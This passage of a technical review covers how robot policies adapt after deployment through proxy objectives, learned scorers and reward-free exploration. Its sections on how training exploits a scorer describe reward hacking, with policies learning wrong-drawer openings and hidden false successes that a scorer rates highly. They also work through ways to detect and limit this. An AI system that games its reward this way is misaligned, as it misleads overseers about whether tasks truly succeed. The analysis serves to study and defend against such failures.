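They offer two explanations. The maze has only a few possible actions, so telling which one the policy took may be too easy to teach the encoder much. They also conjecture that adaptation works only if the gradients of the side task are sufficiently correlated with those of the rewarded task. A standard approximation makes this more precise. After one small step on L, the task loss becomes

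$$J(\theta_e-\eta\nabla L)\;\approx\;J(\theta_e)-\eta\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla L$$

where both gradients are with respect to the encoder's parameters. The dot product ∇J·∇L is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and then the step helps the task. If it is negative, the step that improves the prediction makes the policy worse. In the field, the robot can compute ∇L but not ∇J, because J needs the reward. The prediction error can fall steadily in either case, so it isn't a usable alarm.

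In a maze, predicting actions could teach an encoder different things from recognising rotated images. To recognise a left turn, the encoder only has to detect that the whole picture slid to the right. It doesn't need to record whether the object ahead is a column or a lantern. Recognising a rotated image requires some knowledge of how a scene normally looks, which is closer to what a player needs.

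### A new lens and slipping wheels

Inverse dynamics can also mislead a robot even in a task that suits the method, because a prediction error doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a wheeled robot estimates its distance x from a charging dock using the camera image and multiplies it by w, its only adjustable number, to get its only feature, z = w·x. With w = 1, the feature is the true distance. The prediction head uses the change in z between two images to predict the commanded move. If the robot commands a move of 1 metre and gets 1 metre closer, the prediction is right and the loss is zero.

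Now someone fits a new lens that halves apparent distances. A 1-metre move changes x by only 0.5, so the loss and its slope are

$$L(w)=(1-0.5w)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=-(1-0.5w)$$

At w = 1 the slope is −0.5, so a step of size 0.5 moves w to 1.25. The next step takes it to about 1.44, and after ten steps it is about 1.94. Learning ends at w = 2, where the doubling cancels the lens's effect and a dock 3 metres away reads as 3 metres again.

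Suppose instead that the lens is fine but the floor is wet, and the wheels slip so that each command moves the robot half as far. A command to move one metre again changes x by 0.5. The loss and every gradient step are the same as with the changed lens, so the loss can't distinguish the two faults, and w again goes to 2. But here the camera was accurate, so the robot now estimates that a dock 3 metres away is 6 metres away.

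The wrong reading may not harm the task. If the action head commands a move equal to the reading, the robot commands 6 metres, slips, and travels 3, so it reaches the dock. This may be part of why PAD also did well when Hansen and colleagues changed the physics of a simulated pushing task. Success rose from 70% to 78% with a different hand speed, from 72% to 82% with a different object, and from 48% to 76% when they changed the object, hand speed and arm mount together. But the wrong reading and the slip cancel only when the robot turns a distance into a movement. If the same feature feeds a rule to stop half a metre from a person, the robot stops a quarter of a metre away. Measuring only how often the robot reaches the dock would miss this error.

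The example keeps the prediction head fixed, whereas PAD normally updates it too. If the head has its own multiplier v, also starting at 1, the loss becomes (1 − 0.5vw)², and learning ends with v and w both at about 1.41. Even after a change of lens, the robot then estimates the distance to the dock as about 2.1 metres instead of 3, because the head has absorbed part of the correction. In three simulated tasks, Hansen and colleagues found a negligible difference between fixing the head and updating it, so large networks evidently don't follow this arithmetic closely. Still, fixing the head removes one way for the features to lose their meaning.

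### A second measurement of movement

To tell a changed lens from a changed body, the robot needs a measure of its movement that doesn't come from the camera. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the sensors in the robot's body. An inverse-dynamics model trained on a healthy robot converts the measured movement into the command a healthy robot would have needed to produce it. If the robot sent a command of 1 and the model returns 0.5, the arm is moving half as far as it should. If only the lens had changed, the model would still return 1.

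RoboAda leaves the policy frozen and corrects its commands before they reach the motors. For each direction of movement, it compares three explanations: nothing has changed, the body scales and shifts every command by fixed amounts, or the response depends on the robot's state, as when the arm picks up something heavy. RoboAda tests each explanation on new measurements before fitting it to them, and gives it more weight only if it predicted them well. In simulations where the arm carried out only 30%, 50% or 70% of each command, RoboAda's estimate of that percentage reached the true value within four to six chunks (short sequences of planned commands). Across five policies and eleven hidden physical changes, the average success rate rose from 27.8% to 62.9%.

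Keeping "nothing has changed" among the explanations helps RoboAda avoid making a healthy robot worse. On a robot with no fault, it succeeded 95.0% of the time, the same as the frozen policy. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also wrote their own versions of six methods that learn by gradient steps. Four of these lost more than five percentage points on the healthy robot, and the worst fell to 47.5%. The researchers may have tuned these methods less carefully than their own, and all of these results come from simulation. But the results are consistent with PAD's, where updating an unchanged robot sometimes hurt performance.

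When wheels slip, a sensor on the axle still registers the full rotation, so the wheeled robot would need something else to measure how far it has moved, such as a marker on the wall at a known distance. Correcting for weak movement also creates a safety problem. The test conditions include a steady downward force of 20 newtons, and the method learns to push against it. A person leaning on the arm could produce much the same sensor readings, and the robot would then push harder, so it would need a force limit that the learning can't alter.

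### Changing only a prompt

PAD (2020) used small networks that each performed one task. *TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a large vision-language-action model. During deployment, it keeps the whole model fixed and changes only a latent prompt, a block of numbers that the model receives along with the image and the instruction. These numbers act like extra words in the instruction, but training sets their values and they don't correspond to actual words.

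The proxy objective trains a separate part of the model to predict the position of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper from the image, the instruction and the prompt. The robot's sensors record the correct values, so nobody has to label the data. The developers cut the connection from the prompt to the part of the model that produces actions throughout the first stage of training, and half the time during the second. This pushes information about the robot and the scene into the prompt before the actions depend on the prompt. Without this precaution, merely adding a prompt could make the original policy worse.

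To adapt, the robot first works with the old prompt while the software records about 800 runs, including both successes and failures. The software then trains only the prompt for 500 gradient steps, which takes about 15 minutes on eight data-centre processors. The method is therefore closer to very quick retraining than to continuous learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried updating the prompt after each new sample, but performance fell sharply because the prompt tended to collapse. They suspect the small batch size was the cause.

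On four tasks for a simulated WidowX arm, the base model succeeded 51.1% of the time. Training with the prompt and the proxy objective raised this to 63.5%, and adaptation in the test environment raised it to 67.4%. About three quarters of the improvement came before deployment. The policy had learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment, which reverses the usual move from simulation to real robots. The method hasn't been tested on a physical robot.

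Across 800 matched episodes, adaptation turned 145 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures, a net gain of 31 successes. Some episodes would have flipped anyway, because the model chooses its actions partly at random, and only a second run with the old prompt would show how many. An operator can't assume that such an update fixes some failures without causing others. The average is also the wrong measure if the new successes involve sponges and some of the new failures involve hot pans, which are more dangerous to mishandle.

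In individual runs, the gains mostly came from a few decisive moments. For example, two runs were nearly identical until the arm grasped a carrot. With the new prompt, the arm then lifted the carrot, but with the old one it kept pressing down towards the table as if it hadn't yet grasped it.

### Copying successful attempts

The method in *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) changes more of the model but also needs more information. At each decision point, a small VLA proposes eight sequences of actions. A separate verifier network, trained to prefer actions close to those recorded in successful runs, scores the proposals, and the robot executes a weighted average of them. After ten attempts at a task, the software uses the successful ones to train the model to produce those averaged actions without the verifier.

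The training changes 370,000 parameters through LoRA, which keeps a network's original weights fixed and learns small additions to some of its layers. On 40 simulated tasks, the model's success rate rose from 54.1% to 70.6%, with 34 tasks improving and five getting worse. Hiratsuka and colleagues point out that their system doesn't check updates and can't return to the earlier version, so it would have kept the five bad updates.

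The success label is effectively a reward, with one number per attempt. In a home, a person or a success detector would have to provide it, and a faulty detector would put failed attempts among the examples the model copies. Hiratsuka and colleagues also tried learning from every attempt, successful or not. On the ordinary tasks, the model still improved to 64.4%. On 140 tasks with altered conditions, the gain was 3.9 points with the label and only 0.7 without it, which is within the margin of error. The verifier's scores alone were of little use in unfamiliar conditions, where a deployed robot needs help most. Even with the label, 66 of those 140 tasks produced no success in ten attempts, so the model had nothing to copy and did not change.

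*Juno* (2026) trains a world model on everything the robot does, including failed attempts, because a failed grasp shows how objects respond just as well as a successful one. It then trains the policy only on verified successes, mainly through LoRA. The robot can therefore use unscored experience to improve its predictions without imitating unverified actions.

### Choosing what may change

PAD changes only an encoder, TTT-VLA only a prompt, and RoboAda only a correction to each command. Verify, Act, Distill changes only a set of added weights. Restricting what can change keeps training from overwriting skills held in the other weights, and it lets the operator store the original values of a small block of parameters and put them back, which restores the tested policy exactly. A small correction may also be easy to interpret. If RoboAda estimates that the elbow delivers half of each commanded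 movement, a technician can check the elbow, whereas nobody can inspect an updated encoder and see what it has learned.

However, the robot can correct only what those parameters can express. RoboAda, for example, can't compensate for a dirty camera. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that their prompt mostly corrects single wrong actions and doesn't produce longer recoveries, which they think may limit how much it can ever improve a policy. Some methods can change more of the robot's behavior, but at greater risk. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy itself, using a frozen network's estimates of future reward in place of the missing reward.

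Restricting what a robot can adjust also determines in advance which cause it will attribute discrepancies to. In the example of the lens and the wheels, the robot could change only w, so it treated every discrepancy as a fault in its vision. Suppose the developer instead fixes w at 1 and lets the robot adjust its estimate of how far a command moves it. Whether the lens is changed or the wheels start slipping, that estimate falls to half, and the robot doubles its commands. Doubling is right for slipping wheels. With a new lens, the robot still reaches the dock, because it sees half the distance and doubles the command, but if its owner tells it to back up 1 metre, it backs up 2.

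Allowing only some parameters to change, even a small number, also does not keep the behaviour close to what engineers tested. In the maze, the policy lost most of its skill even though the action head never changed, because the features reaching that head had changed. To bound the behaviour, a developer has to limit the actions themselves.

### Two tests for a proxy

Before relying on a proxy objective, a developer should check whether the robot can observe the prediction target in the field and whether lowering the proxy loss improves task performance.

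| Proxy objective | Source of the target in the field | Does lowering the loss help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The robot's record of its own commands | Usually in motor control, but it did harm in all four changed mazes |
| Image rotation | The software that rotated the image | In all four changed mazes, but in only four of nine recoloured motor-control tasks |
| Hand position and gripper state | The robot's sensors, while they stay calibrated | Slightly on average, with many individual losses |
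| Actions from successful attempts | A person or a success detector | On 34 of 40 tasks, if the success labels are right |

The developer can check whether the robot's sensors and logs supply the prediction target by listing them. It is harder to check whether a lower loss helps the task. That requires a reward, so the developer has to do it before release. In a simulator or a test kitchen, the developer can run a frozen copy and an adapting copy on the same tasks, under the changes the robot is likely to meet. The comparison should report how many tasks got worse as well as the average result. It should also include different causes of the same prediction error, such as a new lens and a slippery floor, and measure behavior the task score omits, such as how far from a person the robot stops.

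Letting the policy adapt in its unchanged training environment is one of the most useful tests and the easiest to run. Adapting with inverse dynamics ruined the maze policy even in the maze where it was trained, so a developer who ran this test would have caught the problem without having to think of changes to the maze, such as a new ceiling.

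## Letting the robot score its own attempts

A robot that predicts its own commands can recover an old skill, but its prediction error doesn't show whether an attempt succeeded. A second substitute for reward is a scorer, a learned model that evaluates an attempt from the robot's video and the instruction. It can output success or failure, an estimate of progress, or a value, which forecasts how well the rest of the attempt will go.

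### The scoring loop

A robot usually learns from a scorer in a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task and records its images and actions.
2. The scorer rates the recording, either as a whole or moment by moment.
3. The training software keeps the attempts with high ratings, or gives them more weight.
4. The software updates the policy so that the highly rated actions become more likely.
5. The robot tries again with the new policy.

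A scorer can learn its standards from human demonstrations, if the developer assumes that later images show more progress than earlier ones. It can also learn from the robot's own attempts, after somebody has labelled each as a success or a failure. Or the developer can use a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and rely on what it learned from the internet about open drawers and full cups. All three methods depend on judgements that people made earlier and elsewhere, so the scores may not fit what a particular owner wants in a particular kitchen.

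Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, argue that recordings from deployed robots are hard to use without such judgements. They call the missing step "reward grounding", which means deciding what counts as progress, success or failure for the robot's task. A cup resting on a table is a success if the instruction was to put it down and a failure if the instruction was to pick it up, so the recording can't be scored without knowing the instruction. They also want the system to work out which component caused a failure, because fixing a bad grasp requires a different update from fixing a scorer that misjudged the attempt.

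Their position paper has no experiments, but its argument fits Hiratsuka and colleagues' finding that a policy improved more when it copied only its successful attempts. Both this argument and Behdin and colleagues' claim about missing rewards seem right about learning which results to aim for, but too strong about adapting to a changed camera or motor.

### Adapting during an attempt

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a scorer while the attempt is still going on. Their method, TT-VLA, starts from an existing VLA and a frozen scorer called VLAC, which estimates progress p between 0 and 1 from the images so far and the instruction. The reward for an action is the change in the estimate:

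$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.45 as the gripper closes on a banana, that action gets a reward of 0.05. If the arm then swings away from the plate and the estimate drops to 0.38, the swing gets −0.07. The rewards in an attempt add up to the last estimate minus the first, so moving back and forth adds nothing to the total.

Every eight steps, the software updates a small set of LoRA weights with a version of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. For each recent action it computes ρ, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and it maximises

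$$\min\big(\rho_t r_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,r_t\big)$$

This makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update.

PPO normally also trains a value function, so that it can compare each result with what the policy could expect. Liu and colleagues leave it out, partly because one attempt provides too little data to train it. They also show that a value function equal to the remaining progress, 1 − p, would cancel the reward:

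$$(p_t - p_{t-1}) + (1-p_t) - (1-p_{t-1}) = 0$$

Without a value function, the method scores each action only by its immediate effect. If an arm has to back away from a cup to get a better grip, the estimate may fall at first, and the update then makes that useful movement less likely.

Liu and colleagues tested four VLAs on 15 simulated pick-and-place tasks that differed from the training tasks, with 80 trials for each of three random seeds. The table gives average success rates without and with adaptation.

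| Policy | Changed positions (3 tasks) | Changed appearance (5 tasks) | New objects, containers or wording (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 14.0% → 16.1% | 29.9% → 33.8% | 23.6% → 25.5% |
| OpenVLA | 36.4% → 39.8% | 39.8% → 41.9% | 38.6% → 41.5% |
| OpenVLA-RL | 81.5% → 84.2% | 78.3% → 80.0% | 74.9% → 76.4% |
| TraceVLA | 26.9% → 29.0% | 59.5% → 60.3% | 45.1% → 46.8% |

Success rose in 56 of the 60 combinations of policy and task and stayed the same in the other four. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the consistent pattern probably isn't, unless the researchers tuned the settings on these same tasks. The largest gain was from 20.4% to 29.6%, for OpenVLA with two possible containers on the table. Adaptation also improved on OpenVLA across nine tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten trials each.

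When the software updated OpenVLA after every step instead of every eighth, OpenVLA did worse than the frozen policy on all three tasks in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

TT-VLA needs no human labels or corrections after release. It reloads the original policy at the start of every attempt, so a scoring error can affect the policy for at most 160 steps, but the robot retains nothing from one attempt to the next. Liu and colleagues still warn that imperfect rewards could lead to unsafe behaviour, and they recommend limits on the robot's actions, rules for stopping it, and human monitoring.

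### Estimating the chance of success

Progress is an awkward measure for failed attempts. A robot may lift a bowl, carry it to the plate and then tip it over, and a scorer trained on smooth demonstrations may keep giving high ratings after the bowl has tipped. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a scorer called eVTA₀ to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed, given the images o up to that moment:

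$$p_t = P(\text{success} \mid o_0,\dots,o_t)$$

Each attempt gets only one label, success or failure, at the end. Wu and colleagues estimate the chance of success at earlier moments by using the fact that a correct probability stays the same, on average, from one moment to the next. If a robot holding a bowl has a 70% chance of success now, its chances one moment later must average 70%, with higher values after a steady lift and lower ones after a slip. The software therefore trains each estimate to match the estimate one moment later, and the final estimate to match the label. Over many attempts, the information in the label spreads back to the earlier moments.

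The reward is p − 1, which is never positive. If the reward were p, a robot could collect more of it by staying in a promising position.

Wu and colleagues trained eVTA₀ on 1,600 attempts in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested it on 400 others. It reached 0.98 on a measure of how well a scorer ranks successes above failures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer, a reward model trained mainly on demonstrations, reached 0.85 after additional training on LIBERO. eVTA₀ had some advantage in this comparison, because its training attempts came from the same kind of policy as the test attempts.

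VLAC, the scorer used in TT-VLA, had a result near 0 without additional training and about 0.2 with it. Liu and colleagues used a different simulator, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do suggest that an operator should test a scorer in the setting where the robot will work.

Using a poor scorer can be worse than using none. Wu and colleagues trained a policy on 6,400 simulated attempts with several kinds of reward. On LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate rose by 10.8 points with eVTA₀, fell by 1.4 points with a plain success-or-failure reward, and fell by 13.8 points with Robometer.

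Wu and colleagues also built a version called RL with Evolving Rewards (RLER), which retrains the scorer as the policy changes. A real Franka arm first made 50 attempts with a policy trained on demonstrations. They trained the scorer eVTA₀ on these attempts, then used its rewards to update the policy. The updated policy made another 50 attempts, and they updated the scorer and then the policy again. For comparison, they trained one scorer on all 100 attempts and kept it fixed.

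| Successes in 50 trials | Carrot from a moving conveyor to a plate | Shuttlecock onto another shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32 | 30 |
| RLER, first round | 35 | 38 |
| RLER, second round | 42 | 43 |
| Fixed scorer | 36 | 39 |

Most of the improvement came in conditions the demonstrations didn't cover, such as a carrot near the edge of the arm's reach. In those conditions, successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 25 for the carrot and from 9 to 16 out of 20 for the shuttlecock. The gain over the starting policy is convincing, but the advantage over the fixed scorer, 85 successes against 75 over both tasks, could be chance. The comparison also doesn't show what happens with an outdated scorer, because the fixed one had also trained on attempts from the updated policy.

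eVTA₀ learns without demonstrations, but every attempt it trains on needs a success label. A simulator can generate that label automatically, but in a home a person has to provide it.

### Human verdicts on real robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines success labels and corrections in a method called Recap, described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Recap trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

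People label each attempt as a success or failure, and the software turns the label into rewards. Every step costs 1, a successful ending costs nothing, and a failed ending costs a large fixed amount. A value function then learns to predict the total from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps still to go. Comparing two of its predictions gives the advantage of the actions between them:

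$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. After 50 steps of good folding, it predicts 30 more, so the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, and the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If a sleeve slips during those 50 steps and the value function then predicts 90 more, the advantage is −40.

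Recap trains the policy on both good and bad actions, with a text label marking each action's advantage as positive or negative. Once deployed, the robot always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that was associated with better-than-expected results. An expert can also take over during an attempt, and the software labels every correction positive, on the assumption that experts make good corrections. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly for large mistakes, because taking over is disruptive and doesn't teach finer qualities such as speed.

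After each round, the software retrains the policy and the value function from their original pretrained versions, using all the data collected for the task. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds, although one round was often enough for a large improvement.

The time limits were 200 seconds for a double espresso, 500 for a garment in the varied laundry task and 600 for a box. Recap more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rates. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These results are strong evidence that a learned value function can guide improvement on difficult physical tasks. But people judged the attempts throughout, so the results don't show how well the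 method would work on an unsupervised robot.

| Method | Where the scorer's standards come from | What people supply after release |
|---|---|---|
| TT-VLA | A scorer trained beforehand | The instruction only |
| eVTA₀, fixed | Labelled attempts by the robot | Nothing further for scoring, once the labelled attempts exist |
| RLER | Labelled attempts, renewed each round | A success label for each new training attempt |
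| Recap | Demonstrations and labelled attempts | A success label for each attempt, and optional corrections |

### How training exploits a scorer

A scorer can rate a fixed set of recordings accurately and still cause reward hacking, in which a policy learns behaviour that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Training makes highly rated behaviour more common, whether the rating is right or wrong, so a scoring mistake that affects one recording in fifty at first may affect many more once the policy has changed.

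In *CriticHack* (2026), fine-tuning a drawer-opening policy against the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the same policy was trained on the simulator's own completion signal, only successes increased. The same effect appeared with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and on a physical robot.

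A developer could easily have missed the problem with the wrong-drawer attempts, because both of the usual checks looked fine: Robometer rated successes above failures, and the success rate rose during training. *CriticHack* explains that most of the original failures made little progress and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher. Training therefore turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer attempts, even where successes scored highest.

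In other cases, training produces no real success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's ratings. The model often signaled success too early, and although the predicted reward rose during training, the policy never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success rate a scorer reports with the true rate. If the reported rate is high and the true rate is low, the policy has exploited the scorer. If both are low, the scores were probably too flat or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the first way, while the purpose-built SOLE-R1 model more often failed in the second. The second kind of failure is safer because a robot that reports no progress gives its operator a reason to inspect it. Common scoring errors included missing brief events, misjudging partly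 visible objects, and giving credit because an object was near its target.

*RoboReward* (2026) found similar errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened a drawer as instructed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes scorers that rate the same recording differently when somebody rephrases the instruction.

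### Sixty-three rounds of copying

A small calculation shows how a good scorer can first improve a policy and then ruin it. Suppose that a robot puts cups in a cupboard and that its attempts have three possible outcomes:

- 50% are true successes, and the scorer accepts 95% of them.
- 48% are plain failures, such as a dropped cup, and the scorer accepts 10% of them.
- 2% are false successes, such as a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf and hidden from the camera by the door, and the scorer accepts all of them.

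In each round, the policy learns to reproduce the mix of attempts that the scorer accepted. In the first round, the scorer accepts 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 of all attempts as true successes, 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.048 as plain failures, and 0.02 as false successes. These add up to 0.543, so the new policy's true success rate is 0.475 / 0.543, or 87.5%. After n rounds it is

$$s_n=\frac{0.50\times0.95^n}{0.50\times0.95^n+0.48\times0.10^n+0.02}$$

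| Rounds completed | True success | Plain failure | False success | Scorer's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 93.7% | under 0.1% | 6.3% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 90.0% | under 0.1% | 10.0% | 95.5% |
| 40 | 76.3% | under 0.1% | 23.7% | 96.2% |
| 63 | 49.7% | under 0.1% | 50.3% | 97.5% |

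For the first three rounds, true and false successes both become more common as plain failures become rarer, as happened with the drawers. Once plain failures have almost gone, only the difference between 95% and 100% matters. The ratio of false to true successes starts at 0.04, grows by a factor of 1 / 0.95 (about 5%) in every round, and passes 1 in round 63.

The acceptance rate can't reveal this, because in this loop it never falls. If ā is the average acceptance rate over the present mix of attempts, the next rate is

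$$\bar a_{\text{next}}=\bar a+\frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\bar a}$$

where Var(a) is the variance in acceptance among the kinds of attempt. A variance can't be negative, so the rate goes up even if the scorer is badly wrong.

The calculation assumes that the policy copies the accepted mix exactly, trains only on the latest round and produces no new behaviours. It also assumes a fixed scorer and a very large number of attempts. With only 50 attempts in the first round, there would be a 36% chance of no false successes, leaving the policy none to copy. A policy that explores could find new false successes, and a method that directly maximises the score could reach them in far fewer than 63 rounds.

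### Testing the defences

The developer can look for problems before training starts. *CriticHack* proposes scoring attempts by the initial policy and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. In the cupboard example, any outcome accepted more often than the initial average of 54.3% becomes more common in the first round, and the false successes are clearly above that average. But the developer has to find and recognise the false successes first, and the check will miss any failure that the initial policy never produces.

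During training, a developer can hold out a second scorer that never influences the policy. Suppose it accepts half of the first scorer's false successes and otherwise agrees with it. The second scorer's acceptance rate peaks at 92.9% after round three, then falls to 84.3% by round 40 and 72.4% by round 63, while the first scorer's rate keeps rising, which clearly warns the developer of a problem. If the second scorer accepts the same false successes as the first, it gives no warning, and the drawer results suggest that different reward models can share a weakness. The held-out scorer also becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose which version of the policy to keep.

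Human checks of a random sample work well in the example. After round three, 4.7% of the accepted attempts are false successes. A person who inspects 20 accepted attempts has a 62% chance of finding at least one false success, and inspecting 60 raises the chance to 94%. The sample has to include attempts with high scores, since a reviewer who looks only at doubtful cases will miss these false successes. The reviewer may also need to look inside the cupboard, because the video that misled the scorer could mislead a person too.

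Checking can also correct the training data. If a reviewer inspects a random 10% of accepted attempts in every round and removes the failures, the effective acceptance rate of false successes drops from 100% to 90%. This is below the 95% rate for true successes, so false successes eventually disappear from the data. In general, people must check a larger share of accepted attempts than the share of true successes that the scorer rejects. If the scorer accepted only 70% of true successes, people would have to check more than 30% of accepted attempts. A scorer that wrongly rejects good work, as with the opened drawer that received 2 out of 5, therefore makes exploitation harder to stop.

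Comparing several scorers takes less human time, and the software can set aside any attempt on which they disagree. This helps when their errors differ, but agreement doesn't prove that a rating is right. Liu and colleagues tested TTRL, a related method from language models in which a model samples several answers and is rewarded for matching the majority. With two VLAs on three tasks, it produced lower success rates than the frozen policies in all six cases. Requiring unanimous verdicts also rejects more true successes, so adding a scorer helps only if it removes a larger share of the false successes than of the true ones.

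A limit on the distance from the reference policy works differently, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the failure. Training maximises the score minus β times a measure of how far the new policy's choices have moved from the reference. Amin and colleagues give the standard solution for one such measure, in which each action's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by an exponential factor and then rescaled. Applied to whole outcomes in the cupboard example, with the acceptance rate a as the score, it becomes

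$$p_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}\;e^{a/\beta}$$

With β = 0.25, the policy settles at 92.5% true success and 4.5% false success, and more training doesn't change that. The limit prevents the later collapse, but the result is about three points below the best possible, and the policy has more than twice as many false successes as the original. With β = 0.01, the limit is too weak and false successes reach 86%.

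The reference also has to stay fixed. If the developer replaces it with the latest policy after every round, keeping β at 0.25, false successes overtake true ones in round 17. Restarting from the pretrained model, as Recap does, doesn't fully solve this problem, because any false successes that people have mislabelled remain in the training data.

Finally, the developer can retrain the scorer on the policy's new behaviour, as RLER does. In the cupboard example, 1,000 attempts contain about 20 false successes under the original policy and about 45 after round three, so the newer recordings offer more examples of what the scorer gets wrong. But they contain only about one plain failure, so the developer should also keep the older recordings in the training set. With batches of 50 attempts, the number Wu and colleagues used on the real arm, the scorer would get only one or two false successes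 per round to learn from.

Retraining the scorer helps only if the new labels are independent of it. If the old scorer labels the new attempts, it will label some failures as successes, and the retrained scorer will learn the same mistake from more examples.

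## Using experience that carries no reward

Retraining a scorer requires new labels from people, but a working robot records far more than anyone will label. A developer can store the unlabelled recordings for later use. For example, a recording of an arm pulling on a drawer shows how the drawer moves, which is useful whether the owner later wants it open or shut.

### Exploring first and choosing the task later

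*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function and must compute a good policy for it from the recordings alone.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learns policies that get there as often as possible.
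2. It runs these policies, picking among them at random, and records the results.
3. It counts how often each action led from one state to another and turns the counts into estimated probabilities.
4. When a reward function arrives, it computes the best policy for those probabilities.

With high probability, every policy it computes has an expected total reward within ε of the best possible. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, even if someone picks them to be as awkward as possible. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of exploration episodes K that the guarantee takes lies in the range

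$$\frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}\;\lesssim\;K\;\lesssim\;\frac{S^2AH^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

The upper figure is enough for their algorithm, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer episodes than the lower one. If the agent knows the reward in advance, about SAH²/ε² episodes suffice, so not knowing the task multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly S. Adding ten independent yes-or-no facts to the state, such as whether each of ten cupboards is open, multiplies the number of states by 1,024 and the number of episodes by about a million.

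Later algorithms reduced the dependence on H. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes an algorithm for the case where only N reward functions can come up. The amount of data it needs grows with S and the logarithm of N, instead of with S². At least in theory, a robot therefore needs far less exploration if its operator can list its possible tasks.

The guarantee is also less useful for safety when some outcomes are much worse than others. The algorithm ignores states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability. Jin and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so such a state barely changes the total. If a pan fire is 1,000 times as bad as a dropped cup, fitting both penalties into that range shrinks the cup's penalty to a thousandth of it. ε then has to be 1,000 times smaller before the policy handles cups properly, and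 K grows by a factor of a million.

The bound is of little direct use for a robot with a camera. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a real camera almost never produces the same image twice, so the counts in step 3 never build up. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of an action's results stay fixed, but they change as the robot's joints wear.

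One way around the image problem is to describe states by d features. For this approach, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound of order d³H⁶/ε², which does not depend on the number of states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) restates the two phases for problems where the probability of each next state depends linearly on known features. That condition is hard to check for features that a neural network has learned from kitchen images.

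Humanoid robots now use the two-phase idea, but without the guarantee. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains one policy in simulation, without a task reward, and transfers it to a real humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. The policy takes an extra input z, a list of numbers that selects a behaviour. When someone supplies a reward function, the software converts it into a z without further training the policy. *BFM-Zero* builds on the forward-backward method, which computes z by averaging learned descriptions of stored states, each weighted by the state's reward.

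*I-BFM* (2026) extends this approach to handling objects. It combines reward-free exploration with two collections of unlabelled motion recordings, and people supply rewards afterwards to elicit carrying, pushing and kicking. These systems show that a body far too complex for a table of states can learn before it receives a task. They are weak evidence for letting a robot explore someone's kitchen, because *BFM-Zero* explored in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

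### What to explore when there is no task

Without a task, the robot needs some other reason to prefer one action to another. A novelty bonus rewards rarely tried actions, classically in proportion to 1/√n, where n is how often the robot has taken that action in that state. A prediction-error bonus rewards outcomes that the world model got wrong:

$$r_t = \lVert o_{t+1}-\hat o_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

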